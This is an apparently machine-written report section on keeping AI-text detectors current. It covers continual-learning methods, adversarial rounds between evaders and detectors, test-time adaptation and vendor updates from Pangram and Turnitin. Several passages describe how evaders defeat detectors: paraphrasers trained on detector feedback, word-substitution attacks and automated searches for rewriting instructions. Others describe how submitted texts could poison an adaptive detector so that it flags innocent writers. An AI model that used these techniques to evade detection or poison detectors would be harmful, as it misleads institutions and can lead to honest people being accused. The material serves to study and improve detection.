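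The team also reports a detection rate of 100% at 5% false positives, which is hard to reconcile with the 93.2% at the default threshold. The test used about 2,000 texts, so DAMAGE missed around 136 of them at that threshold. To reach 100%, all of these would have to score between the two thresholds, a range so narrow that only 1.6% of human texts fall within it. The same change in threshold recovered less than a third of the missed texts from ordinary humanizers. The 93.2% figure is probably more reliable.

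This result also comes from a mild attack. The tuned model learned from examples that had happened to pass the detector, but it was never trained on how the detector classified its own writing. MASH's rewriter was trained on that kind of feedback and evaded classifiers much more often, though those classifiers were smaller and had not been trained on humanized text.

### Covering many models at once

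Updating a detector for one model is of limited use if people write with dozens. Nakajima and Mizuno compared ways of covering all 23 versions in their study, using the same scientific abstracts and rewrites as before.

The simplest is to run 23 detectors side by side, each trained on one version, and to flag an abstract if any of them does. This misses almost nothing. It caught 98.6% of the rewrites by Muse-Glimmer, the hardest version, and more of every other version's. But it flagged 11.9% of human abstracts, or about one in eight, although each detector's threshold allowed only 1%. If the detectors' mistakes were independent, the share would be even higher:

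$$1 - 0.99^{23} = 20.6\%$$

The actual share is lower because the detectors make some of the same mistakes. Together, the 23 detectors wrongly flagged about as many abstracts as 13 independent ones would. The share of abstracts wrongly flagged grew with each release, from 1.4% with one detector to 11.9% with all 23, or about half a percentage point for each detector added.

Calibrating the 23 detectors together fixes the false positives. Nakajima and Mizuno converted each detector's score for an abstract into a percentile among human abstracts and set one threshold on the highest of the 23 percentiles. The whole screen then flagged 1.1% of human abstracts, but each detector had to be far stricter than before. If their mistakes were independent, each could flag only about 0.04% of human abstracts. The added strictness hardly matters for most versions, because their own detectors recognise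 them so easily, but the screen missed 16.4% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

Alternatively, a maintainer can train one detector on rewrites by all the versions, as makers of commercial detectors generally do. This pooled detector flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts but missed 33.8% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites, even though its training data included rewrites by Muse-Glimmer.

| Way of covering 23 versions | Human abstracts flagged | Median detection rate | Muse-Glimmer rewrites missed |
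|---|---|---|---|
| 23 detectors with separate thresholds | 11.9% | 100.0% | 1.4% |
| 23 detectors calibrated together | 1.1% | 99.3% | 16.4% |
| One pooled detector | 0.8% | 97.2% | 33.8% |

The pooled detector may be weak because it had too few examples of each version. To keep the comparison fair, Nakajima and Mizuno trained every detector on 3,164 rewrites, so the pooled detector had only about 138 from each version. The detector trained on Muse-Glimmer alone had 3,164 of its rewrites and missed only 2.6%.

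They tested this by training pooled detectors on all the available rewrites, 23 times as many. On average, these detectors missed 37.9% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites, no better than before, and the miss rate became erratic, ranging from 10.7% to 74.7% across ten repetitions with different random divisions of the papers. In some similar runs with nine or more versions, the detector missed most of the rewrites by the models whose rewrites it had trained on.

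The experiment shows that a maintainer can't simply add each new model's text to the training data and expect the detector to keep up. But a pooled detector might still do better than this one did. The researchers added machine text but no human text, and balanced the two by reusing each human abstract 23 times as often. The detector may have memorised those abstracts instead of learning what human writing has in common. The researchers also kept the original training settings, which a company would adjust for a larger data set.

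A detector trained on many existing models can still miss most of the next one's text. A detector trained on all 11 versions that preceded GPT-5, from three companies, caught 26.7% of GPT-5's rewrites. One trained only on OpenAI's earlier versions caught 26.6%, so adding the other companies' models made almost no difference. Adding them helped more with Meta's Muse-Glimmer. A detector trained only on Meta's earlier models caught 3.8% of its rewrites, while one trained on all 22 earlier versions caught about 42%. By then the training pool included several recent models from other companies, whereas GPT-5 was among the first of its generation.

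### Learning new models without forgetting old ones

Retraining from scratch on everything requires the maintainer to keep all the old data, which licences or privacy rules may forbid. Training the existing detector a little further on the new model's text alone avoids this, but a neural network can lose old skills as it learns new ones, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. The network stores everything it has learned in the same set of adjustable numbers, its weights. Further training changes these weights to reduce errors on the new examples, without checking whether errors on the old ones increase.

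Liu and colleagues measured forgetting in detectors that identify the source of a text. They first trained each detector to distinguish human academic writing from that of four language models, then trained it further on a fifth model. In the second stage, a detector can most easily reduce its training error by attributing more texts to the new model, regardless of who wrote them. After both stages, a RoBERTa classifier, the type of network that Nakajima and Mizuno also used, reached an average F1 of 0.599 on all six sources, compared with 0.840 when it trained on all six at once.

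Several methods of class-incremental learning, which means adding new categories to a trained classifier, are designed to prevent this. One, iCaRL, keeps a few old examples and mixes them into the new training data. With fewer than 100 stored texts, it raised the F1 to 0.663. Another method stores no old texts and limits changes to the network's answers about the old sources. Its F1 was 0.600, nearly the same as with no protection.

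Sun, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *When New Generators Arrive*, take a different approach, ridge feature transfer. They train a network on the first few sources and then freeze it, so that it always turns a given text into the same list of numbers, $z$. Only the last step, which converts those numbers into a score for each source, changes when a new model arrives. For each source $c$, the method stores two sums over that source's texts and the number of texts:

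$$A_c = \sum_{i \in c} z_i z_i^{\top}, \qquad q_c = \sum_{i \in c} z_i$$

The first sum records how strongly each pair of features occurs together, and the second records the total for each feature. The weights of the last step then follow from a formula, with no gradual training:

$$W = \Big(\sum_c \omega_c A_c + \lambda I\Big)^{-1} \big[\,\omega_1 q_1,\ \omega_2 q_2,\ \ldots\,\big]$$

Here $\omega_c$ gives sources with fewer texts more weight, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the solution stable. The predicted source is the one with the highest value in $z^{\top}W$. To add a model, the maintainer computes its two sums, adds them to the formula and solves it again. This gives exactly the same result as refitting the last step to all the texts, old and new, so the last step keeps everything it learned from the old texts and the maintainer no longer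 needs them. One can update an average in the same way, using the old total and count without the individual numbers.

In the main test, with five initial sources and one new one, the method reached an average F1 of 0.886, which was 0.037 higher than the best competing method. It scored 0.902 on the old sources and 0.804 on the new one. In a trial that added GPT-4o-mini to a detector for scientific and technical writing, the overall score stayed above 0.90 with only 5% of the new model's texts. The stored sums can take as little as 46 MiB, but this most compact form merges the sources' sums, so the maintainer can't add more texts by an old model later.

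Adding several models in turn was harder. On academic texts, the F1 score fell from 0.862 after the first of two additions to 0.838 after the second, while the best competing method's score fell from 0.797 to 0.730.

These scores aren't comparable with those of Liu and colleagues, even though both teams used the same academic texts. iCaRL scored about 0.85 in Sun and colleagues' tests, far above the 0.663 in the earlier study and slightly above what that study achieved by training on everything at once. Sun and colleagues let iCaRL store 100 texts for each old source, which may explain part of the difference, but other training details must have mattered too.

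The frozen network is the method's main weakness. If a new generation of models differs in ways that the network never learned to represent, no change to the last step can recover that information. Sun and colleagues expect the method to deteriorate gradually and suggest retraining the network from time to time. They also found that paraphrasing reduces accuracy. Their main tests used models from 2024 or earlier, so they don't show how well the method would work after a jump as large as the one at GPT-5.

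Both studies mostly concern identifying the source of a text, which is harder than deciding whether a machine wrote it. A detector that mistakes GPT-4o-mini for Llama would still be right to flag the text as machine-written. When Liu and colleagues trained RoBERTa only to separate human from machine text, its F1 was at least 0.98, compared with 0.82 to 0.89 for identifying the source. Forgetting may therefore harm ordinary detection less than these scores suggest, or more if the updated detector attributes human texts to the new model. An average F1 over six sources doesn't show which of these happens.

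Sohail, Zan and colleagues, in *Multi-scale Feature Fusion-based Dynamic Framework using Continual Learning to Identify Text*, did test the human-or-machine question. They divided two public collections into batches of models in rough order of release and updated a detector on each batch in turn. To limit forgetting they used elastic weight consolidation, which adds a second penalty to the ordinary one:

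$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^{*})^2$$

Here $\theta_i^{*}$ is the value of weight $i$ before the update, and $F_i$ estimates how much the detector's earlier predictions depend on that weight. The penalty for changing a weight is therefore small if those predictions barely depend on it and large if they depend on it heavily.

Average accuracy was 95.78% on one collection and 92.39% on the other, 5.88 and 7.98 percentage points higher than a standard model's. The method evidently helps, but an error rate of 4% to 8% is far too high to justify accusing anyone of using AI. The language models ranged from GPT-1 to systems from 2023, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

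Full retraining is probably still the better choice for most maintainers of small detectors who have kept the old data, because it avoids forgetting and takes little computing time. Incremental methods are more useful when the old data is unavailable or the detector is so large that retraining takes a lot of computing time.

### What should trigger an update

Thorat and Caines (2025), in *DACTYL*, argue that detection is a maintenance task. They think detectors are still worth building even though an evader can always train a model against the latest one, and they point out that people who detect malicious bots on social media have been in a similar race since 2010 and haven't given up. On this view, a developer should aim for a detector that lasts a reasonable time and keep looking for its weaknesses after release, to find them before evaders do.

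Thorat and Caines designed their own data set to expose such weaknesses. It includes text from 11 large models given human examples to follow and from 18 smaller models trained further on a particular kind of writing. Many existing detectors did badly on it. Pangram's detector did much better than the other ready-made ones, and Thorat and Caines credit the company's practice of retraining on difficult texts. That is plausible, but Pangram also had far more training data than most of its rivals, and the comparison can't separate the effect of retraining from the effect of more data.

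They also criticise fixed benchmarks because they become outdated as new models and attacks appear, and recommend continually updating a single data set and releasing it in versions, like software. One of their experiments shows why a maintainer shouldn't rely on a familiar test set when deciding whether a new version of a detector is ready. They trained some classifiers with the ordinary objective and others with one that rewards ranking machine texts above human ones. On their own student essays, the ordinary classifier was marginally better. On student essays from other collections, its lowest false-positive rate was 91.4%, compared with 0.7% for the other classifier. Both caught about 85% of the machine-written essays at those settings.

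Updating detectors on a fixed schedule works poorly because they can fail suddenly when a new model is released. A journal that updated its detector every three months might have done so the day before GPT-5 came out, then caught only about a quarter of GPT-5's rewrites until the next update. Nakajima and Mizuno therefore recommend judging whether a detector is current by the model versions released since its last check, rather than by the time that has passed. In their study, 18 of 20 new versions left the detection rate above 85%, so checking after every release would usually have shown that retraining wasn't urgent. Comparing vocabularies can help a maintainer with many detectors decide which to check first.

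A new humanizer can also be a reason to check the detector, because it can defeat the detector even when the underlying models haven't changed. Human writing changes more gradually, so it makes more sense to check the false-positive rate on a regular schedule, provided the maintainer can find recent texts that people certainly wrote. A journal that buys its detector can't retrain it, but it can run the same small test after each release and ask which model versions the vendor last tested the detector on.

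## Repeated rounds between evaders and detectors

A test measures how well a detector handles one disguise at one moment, but in practice evaders and developers respond to each other. Ren and colleagues describe this as a game in which the developer moves first by releasing a detector. The evader then alters machine text until the detector classifies it as human. The developer can release a better version, but the evader can respond to that one too.

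### The advantage of moving last

Evaders have better information than detector developers. Anyone with access to a detector can submit a draft, see the result and try again, so an evader knows whether a disguise worked. The developer receives the same drafts without labels, and a disguised text that passes looks like any other text the detector classified as human.

Each attempt at evasion is also quick and cheap. According to The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake per 24,000 documents*, automated access to Pangram 4 costs $0.05 per 100 words, or 25 cents for a 500-word text. The developer has to prepare a full update to respond. Pangram released four versions between January and July 2026, six to eleven weeks apart. If the public can't query a detector, evaders have to test their texts on a substitute, and evasion that works on the substitute carries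 over only partly to the real detector.

Let $D(f,h)$ be the share of machine text that detector $f$ catches when evaders use disguise $h$, with every detector held to the same false-positive rate. A developer who moves first can guarantee only the left side of this inequality, while one who moves last can get the right side:

$$\max_f \min_h D(f,h) \;\le\; \min_h \max_f D(f,h)$$

In the earlier example with two features, a rule based on predictability catches 93% of plain machine text and 7% of text disguised with slang. A rule based on slang does the reverse. A developer who must publish one of these rules catches 7%, because evaders choose whichever kind of text it misses. A developer who can choose a rule after seeing the texts catches 93%.

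A rule that covers both features catches 88% of either kind at the same false-positive rate, so a detector loses little by moving first when there are only two possibilities. The same calculation gives 72% for ten such features, each open to its own disguise, and 46% for a hundred. The rate falls because a detector that moves first has to divide a fixed number of false positives among all the disguises that might appear, while one that moves last can use them all on the disguise in use. But moving last doesn't help against a perfect imitation, because the total variation bound holds whatever the order of moves.

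### Playing the rounds during training

Developers can play some of the rounds themselves before they release a detector. Hu, Chen and Ho (2023), in *RADAR*, trained a detector and a paraphraser against each other. They first had a language model continue the openings of 160,000 human-written web documents. In each training step, the paraphraser reworded some of this machine text and received a reward equal to the detector's estimated probability that a human had written the result. The detector then trained on human text $x_h$, machine text $x_m$ and paraphrased text $x_p$, with the penalty

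$$L = -\log D(x_h) - \lambda \log\big(1-D(x_m)\big) - \lambda \log\big(1-D(x_p)\big)$$

Here $D(x)$ is the detector's probability that a human wrote text $x$. Setting $\lambda$ to 0.5 kept the two kinds of machine text from outweighing the human text. The steps continued until the detector stopped improving on separate texts.

Hu and colleagues then tested RADAR on text reworded by GPT-3.5, which had not been used in training. The average AUROC was 0.857, compared with 0.651 for the best of six other detectors. On machine text that had not been reworded, RADAR scored 0.856 and the best other detector 0.904, so making RADAR robust seems to have reduced its accuracy somewhat on such text. Setting $\lambda$ to 0.6 improved both results for one language model, which suggests that better tuning could recover some of the loss.

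These averages are a poor guide to performance at a strict threshold, where RADAR did poorly in Cheng and colleagues' later tests, even on unaltered machine text.

Zhou, He and Sun (2024) ran ten rounds of attack and retraining in *Humanizing Machine-Generated Content*. Their attack replaced influential words in machine text with similar ones until the detector classified it as human-written. In each round, they attacked the current detector with about 9,000 new texts, trained it further on 80% of the results and kept the rest for testing.

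| Round | Altered text caught | Time per attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 9 seconds |
| 3 | 4.8% | 21 seconds |
| 4 | 32.6% | 26 seconds |
| 5 | 58.9% | 30 seconds |
| 6 | 78.3% | 32 seconds |
| 8 | 90.2% | 33 seconds |
| 10 | 85.1% | 32 seconds |

The detector hardly improved until it had trained on about 20,000 altered texts, and it stopped improving after about 50,000. If each draft succeeds or fails independently, an evader would need about seven drafts on average to get one past the round-ten detector, which would take less than four minutes of computing.

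As the detector improved, it also wrongly flagged more human writing. If the test sets contained equal numbers of human and machine texts, the published precision implies that the share of human texts wrongly flagged rose from about 4% in round one to 10% in round eight. Zhou and colleagues judged the detector impractical for real use because it still missed about a tenth of the altered text. The attack followed the same procedure in every round, so the experiment doesn't show how well the detector would handle a new one.

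In *Iron Sharpens Iron*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) updated the attacker and the detector in the same training step, so the detector trained on easy disguises first and harder ones as the attacker improved. The attacker replaces influential words, then restores any originals it can while still evading detection. The detector, GREATER-D, trains on both the original and the altered version of each text.

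Across 17 tests of altered text, attacks on GREATER-D succeeded 5.5% of the time on average, compared with 45.2% for the same type of classifier without this training. Its lead over the best earlier defence is larger than the 0.67 percentage points reported in the paper's abstract, because that defence's average of 6.2% covers only the 11 easier tests, on which GREATER-D averaged 1.8%. Among the other defences tested on all 17, the best averaged 15.7%.

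GREATER-D did much worse against the attacker it had trained with. Joint training cut that attacker's success rate from 96.6% against the undefended classifier to 46.1%, and raised the average number of queries it needed from 63 to 191. The other five attacks that repeatedly queried the detector succeeded only 5% to 6% of the time. These rates cover only machine text, so they don't show whether GREATER-D flags more human writing.

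Allowing the attacker more queries during training cut the success rate of a paraphrasing attack from 10.8% to 3.5%, but required more computation. All three projects ended with a detector that was no longer updated, however, so evaders can still adapt to it after its release.

### Three rounds with retraining

Masrour and colleagues ran a single round, training an attacker against their own detector, DAMAGE. Ren and colleagues ran three, using scientific abstracts from 2020 and the open model gpt-oss-120b. In each round, the evader looked for instructions that would make the model rewrite machine text to pass the current detector without changing the content. The developer then retrained the detector on labelled text from all the earlier rounds. A second detector used test-time adaptation, adjusting to the new texts without labels showing whether a person or a machine wrote them.

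The researchers couldn't retrain Pangram, so they tested it separately. The last column of the table follows from the other two.

| Detector and text | Machine text caught | Balanced accuracy | Human text wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram, ordinary rewrites | 96% | 98% | 0% |
| Pangram, disguised rewrites | 27% | 63.5% | 0% |
| Retrained detector, third round | 49.2% | 69.3% | 11% |
| Adaptive detector, third round | 99% | 94.4% | 10% |

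Pangram judged whole abstracts, and the researchers gave it half credit for the verdict "AI-assisted". The other two detectors had the much harder task of judging single sentences. Those two wrongly flagged human sentences at about the same rate, so the adaptive detector didn't catch more machine text just by flagging more sentences overall. But a 10% false-positive rate is far too high to justify accusing anyone, and the 99% might fall a good deal at a stricter threshold.

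The two detectors in the third round also faced different texts. The evader had designed one set to beat the retrained detector, and the other to beat the previous version of the adaptive detector, which had since trained on unlabelled examples from the same source. Without such examples, the adaptive detector could also be beaten. The gap between 49% and 99% therefore mainly reflects the advantage of moving last. A conventional detector trained on labelled examples of the evader's newest text would probably have done well too, but adaptation removes the need to wait for those labels.

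The evader needed more attempts to beat later detectors: 10 to find instructions that worked against Pangram, 15 against the conventional detector in the second round and 35 in the third. The researchers call this evidence anecdotal, and the first figure is for a different detector from the other two. If each round does make the next one harder, evasion could eventually take much more effort, but 35 automated attempts are still a small obstacle.

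Evading an adaptive detector might also make rewrites less accurate. The researchers had GPT-5.5 compare 100 abstracts with their rewrites under each set of instructions. Most rewrites preserved the content well, but those aimed at the adaptive detector in the third round invented and omitted more material. These errors didn't predict which texts evaded detection, so the evader hadn't succeeded simply by writing nonsense.

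### How test-time adaptation works

Comparing texts that are disguised in the same way can reveal the disguise even if no single text does. Ren and colleagues recount a New York Times story about two professors who asked students to admit to forbidden AI use. The phrase "sincerely apologize" would have meant nothing in one reply, but it appeared in an unusually large share of them, which suggested that many students had used AI to write the apology.

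The study's main method uses texts that the developer has verified as human-written and a batch of incoming texts whose authors are unknown. It trains the detector to label as little of the batch human as possible while still labelling the verified texts human.

Suppose a batch of 1,000 texts contains 400 human texts, 300 plain machine texts and 300 disguised ones. A frozen detector that misses the disguise labels 700 of them human. Training lowers that number, but it can't go below 400 if the people in the batch write like those in the verified set, because the detector has to keep labeling such writing human. It reaches 400 only when the detector labels all 600 machine texts correctly. The developer doesn't need to know how many texts in the batch are human.

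Written as an optimisation, with $H$ for verified human text and $U$ for the unlabelled batch, the problem is

$$\min_f \; P_U\big(f(X)=\text{human}\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad P_H\big(f(X)=\text{human}\big)=1$$

If the batch consists of human text, plain machine text $A$ and disguised text $B$ in shares $\lambda_H$, $\lambda_A$ and $\lambda_B$, any detector that meets the condition has

$$P_U(\text{human}) = \lambda_H + \lambda_A P_A(\text{human}) + \lambda_B P_B(\text{human}) \;\ge\; \lambda_H$$

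The two sides are equal only when the detector labels no machine text as human. In the example with two features, the batch would contain a cluster of slangy texts unlike anything in the verified set, and the detector could reduce the number of texts it labels as human by starting to use slang as a feature.

The proof assumes that the human texts in the batch come from the same distribution as the verified ones, and that some detector of the chosen type can separate human from machine text perfectly. It also assumes unlimited data. With a limited sample, a large neural network could memorise the verified texts and label everything else as machine-written.

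The practical version therefore estimates how much of the batch is human, assuming that only human texts get the most human-looking scores. If 30% of verified human texts score above a very high cut-off and 12% of the batch does, then about 12/30, or 40%, of the batch must be human. The method sets aside the most human-looking 40%, trains the detector to treat the rest as machine-written, and repeats both steps as the detector improves.

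Ren and colleagues varied the number of disguised sentences in the batch from 0 to 15,000 and found that a small number was enough for the adaptive detector to do much better than the conventional one. They also tried a method that updates the detector continuously without full retraining. It hides words in the incoming texts and trains the network to predict them, which adjusts the layers that represent the text but not the final layer, which classifies it. The method adapted well to streams of half human and half disguised text, even with only two abstracts per update.

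The approach also worked on models that the detector had no labelled examples of, with detection rates close to or above those of a detector trained on the right model. It might therefore have shortened failures such as Pangram's on GPT-5.4. But adaptation can slightly reduce accuracy when nothing important has changed. On RAID, a public benchmark, the researchers tested 11 fixed alterations, such as misspellings and swapped synonyms, and a mixture of them all. The conventional detector caught slightly more machine text in ten of the 12 tests. The adaptive detector had a large advantage only when letters were replaced with look-alikes, where it caught 100% of machine text and the conventional detector caught 60%.

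### When adaptation can fail

Adaptation needs a batch with enough machine-written text. In the three-round game, machines had written 75% of the sentences in the unlabelled training batches, far more than most teachers or editors would expect. When the share is smaller, errors in estimating it are more serious. Suppose the method underestimates the human share of 1,000 texts by five percentage points. If 750 texts are machine-written, it treats 800 as machine-written, and at least 50 of those (6%) are human-written. If only 50 are machine-written, it treats 100 as machine-written, and at least half of those are human-written.

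The disguised texts also have to resemble each other. This is plausible when thousands of students use the same few humanizers, but less so when each evader has a model imitate a different person. A journal that receives one fine-tuned imitation among 500 manuscripts has no group of similar texts to learn from.

The need for suitable human text is probably the most serious limitation, because the method treats unfamiliar writing in the batch as evidence of machine writing. In tests on RAID, Ren and colleagues used verified human text of one kind, such as book summaries or news, and tested the detector on another kind. Across five such pairs, the adaptive detector wrongly flagged between 33% and 87% of human texts. The conventional detector did worse, at 76% to 90%. The adaptive detector's AUROC stayed between 0.86 and 0.97, so a new threshold could prevent many of these errors, but setting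 one requires human text of the right kind.

If human writing has changed, a developer can reverse the method by labelling fresh machine text and letting the detector adapt to the human text in the batch. In the simulation of drift from 2010 to 2020, this kept the false-positive rate at about 10%, while the conventional detector's nearly doubled. But the reversed method caught less machine text than the conventional detector. Ren and colleagues didn't test what happens when human and machine writing change at the same time, which is the situation developers face.

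Their evaders also didn't face a detector that kept adapting. The batch stayed the same while the evader searched for working instructions, and the detector adapted only afterwards. The researchers consider this a conservative test, because a constantly changing detector would be harder to beat. They may be right, but an evader who expects adaptation could plan for it, for example by not disguising every text in the same way. The experiment ended after the detector adapted, so it doesn't show whether the detector would still work once evaders responded.

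Evaders might also mislead the detector through the texts they submit. Ren and colleagues acknowledge this risk, known as data poisoning, but didn't test it. The verified human texts offer some protection, since outsiders can't alter them. But machine texts with extremely human-looking scores could inflate the estimated human share, and the method would then set aside more machine text as human.

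Poisoning could also make the detector flag innocent people. Suppose that 1% of verified human texts have a certain style, and that half of a batch is human. Human texts in that style should then make up 0.5% of the batch. If somebody submits enough machine text in the same style to raise the style's share to 10%, machines will have written 95% of the texts in that style. A detector that flags the style would usually be right, but it would wrongly flag every honest person who writes that way. A public website where anyone can submit thousands of texts is more exposed to this than a university that accepts one essay per student.

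Even without an attack, a person's result would depend partly on what other people had submitted. The detector could clear a student's essay in one batch and flag the same essay in the next, which would make an accusation hard to explain or appeal. An institution would at least have to keep a copy of the detector version that produced each verdict.

### Moves in the market

Companies go through the same rounds more slowly, and most of what is known about their updates comes from their own statements. Turnitin launched its first AI detector in early 2023 and added detection of AI-paraphrased text in July 2024, according to Plagiarism Today's *Turnitin Launches Anti-AI Humanizer Feature* (2025). On 27 August 2025, Turnitin (2025) announced that its detector could also recognise text altered by humanizers. News in the Channel's *Turnitin now includes AI Bypasser Detection* reported that the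 feature supported only English at first.

In *You've asked and we've listened*, a post to customers about the same update, Turnitin said it could detect GPT-5 text without having trained on it specifically. That may be true, but a vendor's statement is weak evidence, and Nakajima and Mizuno's detectors mostly failed on GPT-5 when trained only on its predecessors.

Turnitin has also tried to avoid the contest between evaders and detectors. In May 2025 it introduced Clarity, a controlled environment where students write their work, so that teachers don't have to rely only on the finished text.

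On 23 January 2025, Pangram announced a model that caught over 90% of high-quality humanized text (Masrour, 2025, *Pangram can now detect AI humanizers*). In a later test, apparently from August 2025, the company reported detection rates above 90% for each of 20 humanizers and paraphrasing tools. It released version 3.1 on 16 January 2026 (Emi, Thai and colleagues, 2026, *Pangram 3.1*) and version 3.2 on 27 February. Thai (2026), in *Introducing Pangram 3.2*, promised that version 3.2 would improve detection incrementally without increasing false accusations.

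OpenAI released GPT-5.4 six days after that, and Pangram at first reported near-perfect detection of the new model's text. But on 13 May, the company acknowledged in *Meet Pangram 3.3!* (2026) that its detector had been classifying some text from the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models as human. The fix arrived almost ten weeks after GPT-5.4's release.

In the same announcement, the company said that version 3.3 caught twice as many commercially humanized texts as version 3.2, so version 3.2 must have caught at most half of the texts in that test. Less than a year earlier, the company had reported catching over 90% of texts from every humanizer it tried. Humanizers may have improved in the meantime, or the company may have moved to a harder test, perhaps by collecting texts that its detector had missed. Either way, the earlier figures were a poor guide to how the detector would do in 2026.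 Karr and colleagues' success against version 3.2 with a single humanizer also suggests this.

Ren and colleagues still found instructions that defeated version 3.3.2, a corrected release from 18 May. But *Pangram 3.3* (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the company's own tests, the detector missed 0.00% of 48,443 machine-written academic texts. Those texts probably resembled the detector's training data, since version 3.3.2 missed about a third of Nakajima and Mizuno's rewritten abstracts, which were not written to evade detection.

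Pangram 4 followed on 29 July 2026. Pangram's *Pangram 4 Technical Report* (2026) gives the detector's miss rate as 0.34% and its false-positive rate as 0.0041% in the abstract. The abstract also gives an AUROC of 0.9916, which can't come from the same test, because a detector with those two error rates must have an AUROC of at least 0.996. According to The Decoder, Pangram claims that the new version catches 98.83% of AI text from 13 common humanizers. The independent failures described above concern earlier versions, so they neither confirm nor refute these figures. Ren and colleagues note that several groups are fine-tuning models to evade detectors such as Pangram.

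A developer has one lasting advantage over an evader, who can't alter a text after handing it in. A disguise that works today may fail against next year's detector if somebody has kept the text and checks it again. This recheck doesn't happen automatically. The University of Bristol's *Turnitin AI detection update* (2025) told staff that they would have to resubmit any work checked before 27 August 2025 to have it checked for humanizers. After another update that November, the university's *Turnitin AI writing reports update* (2025) warned that a student's final submission might receive a different score from an earlier draft because the detector had changed in between.
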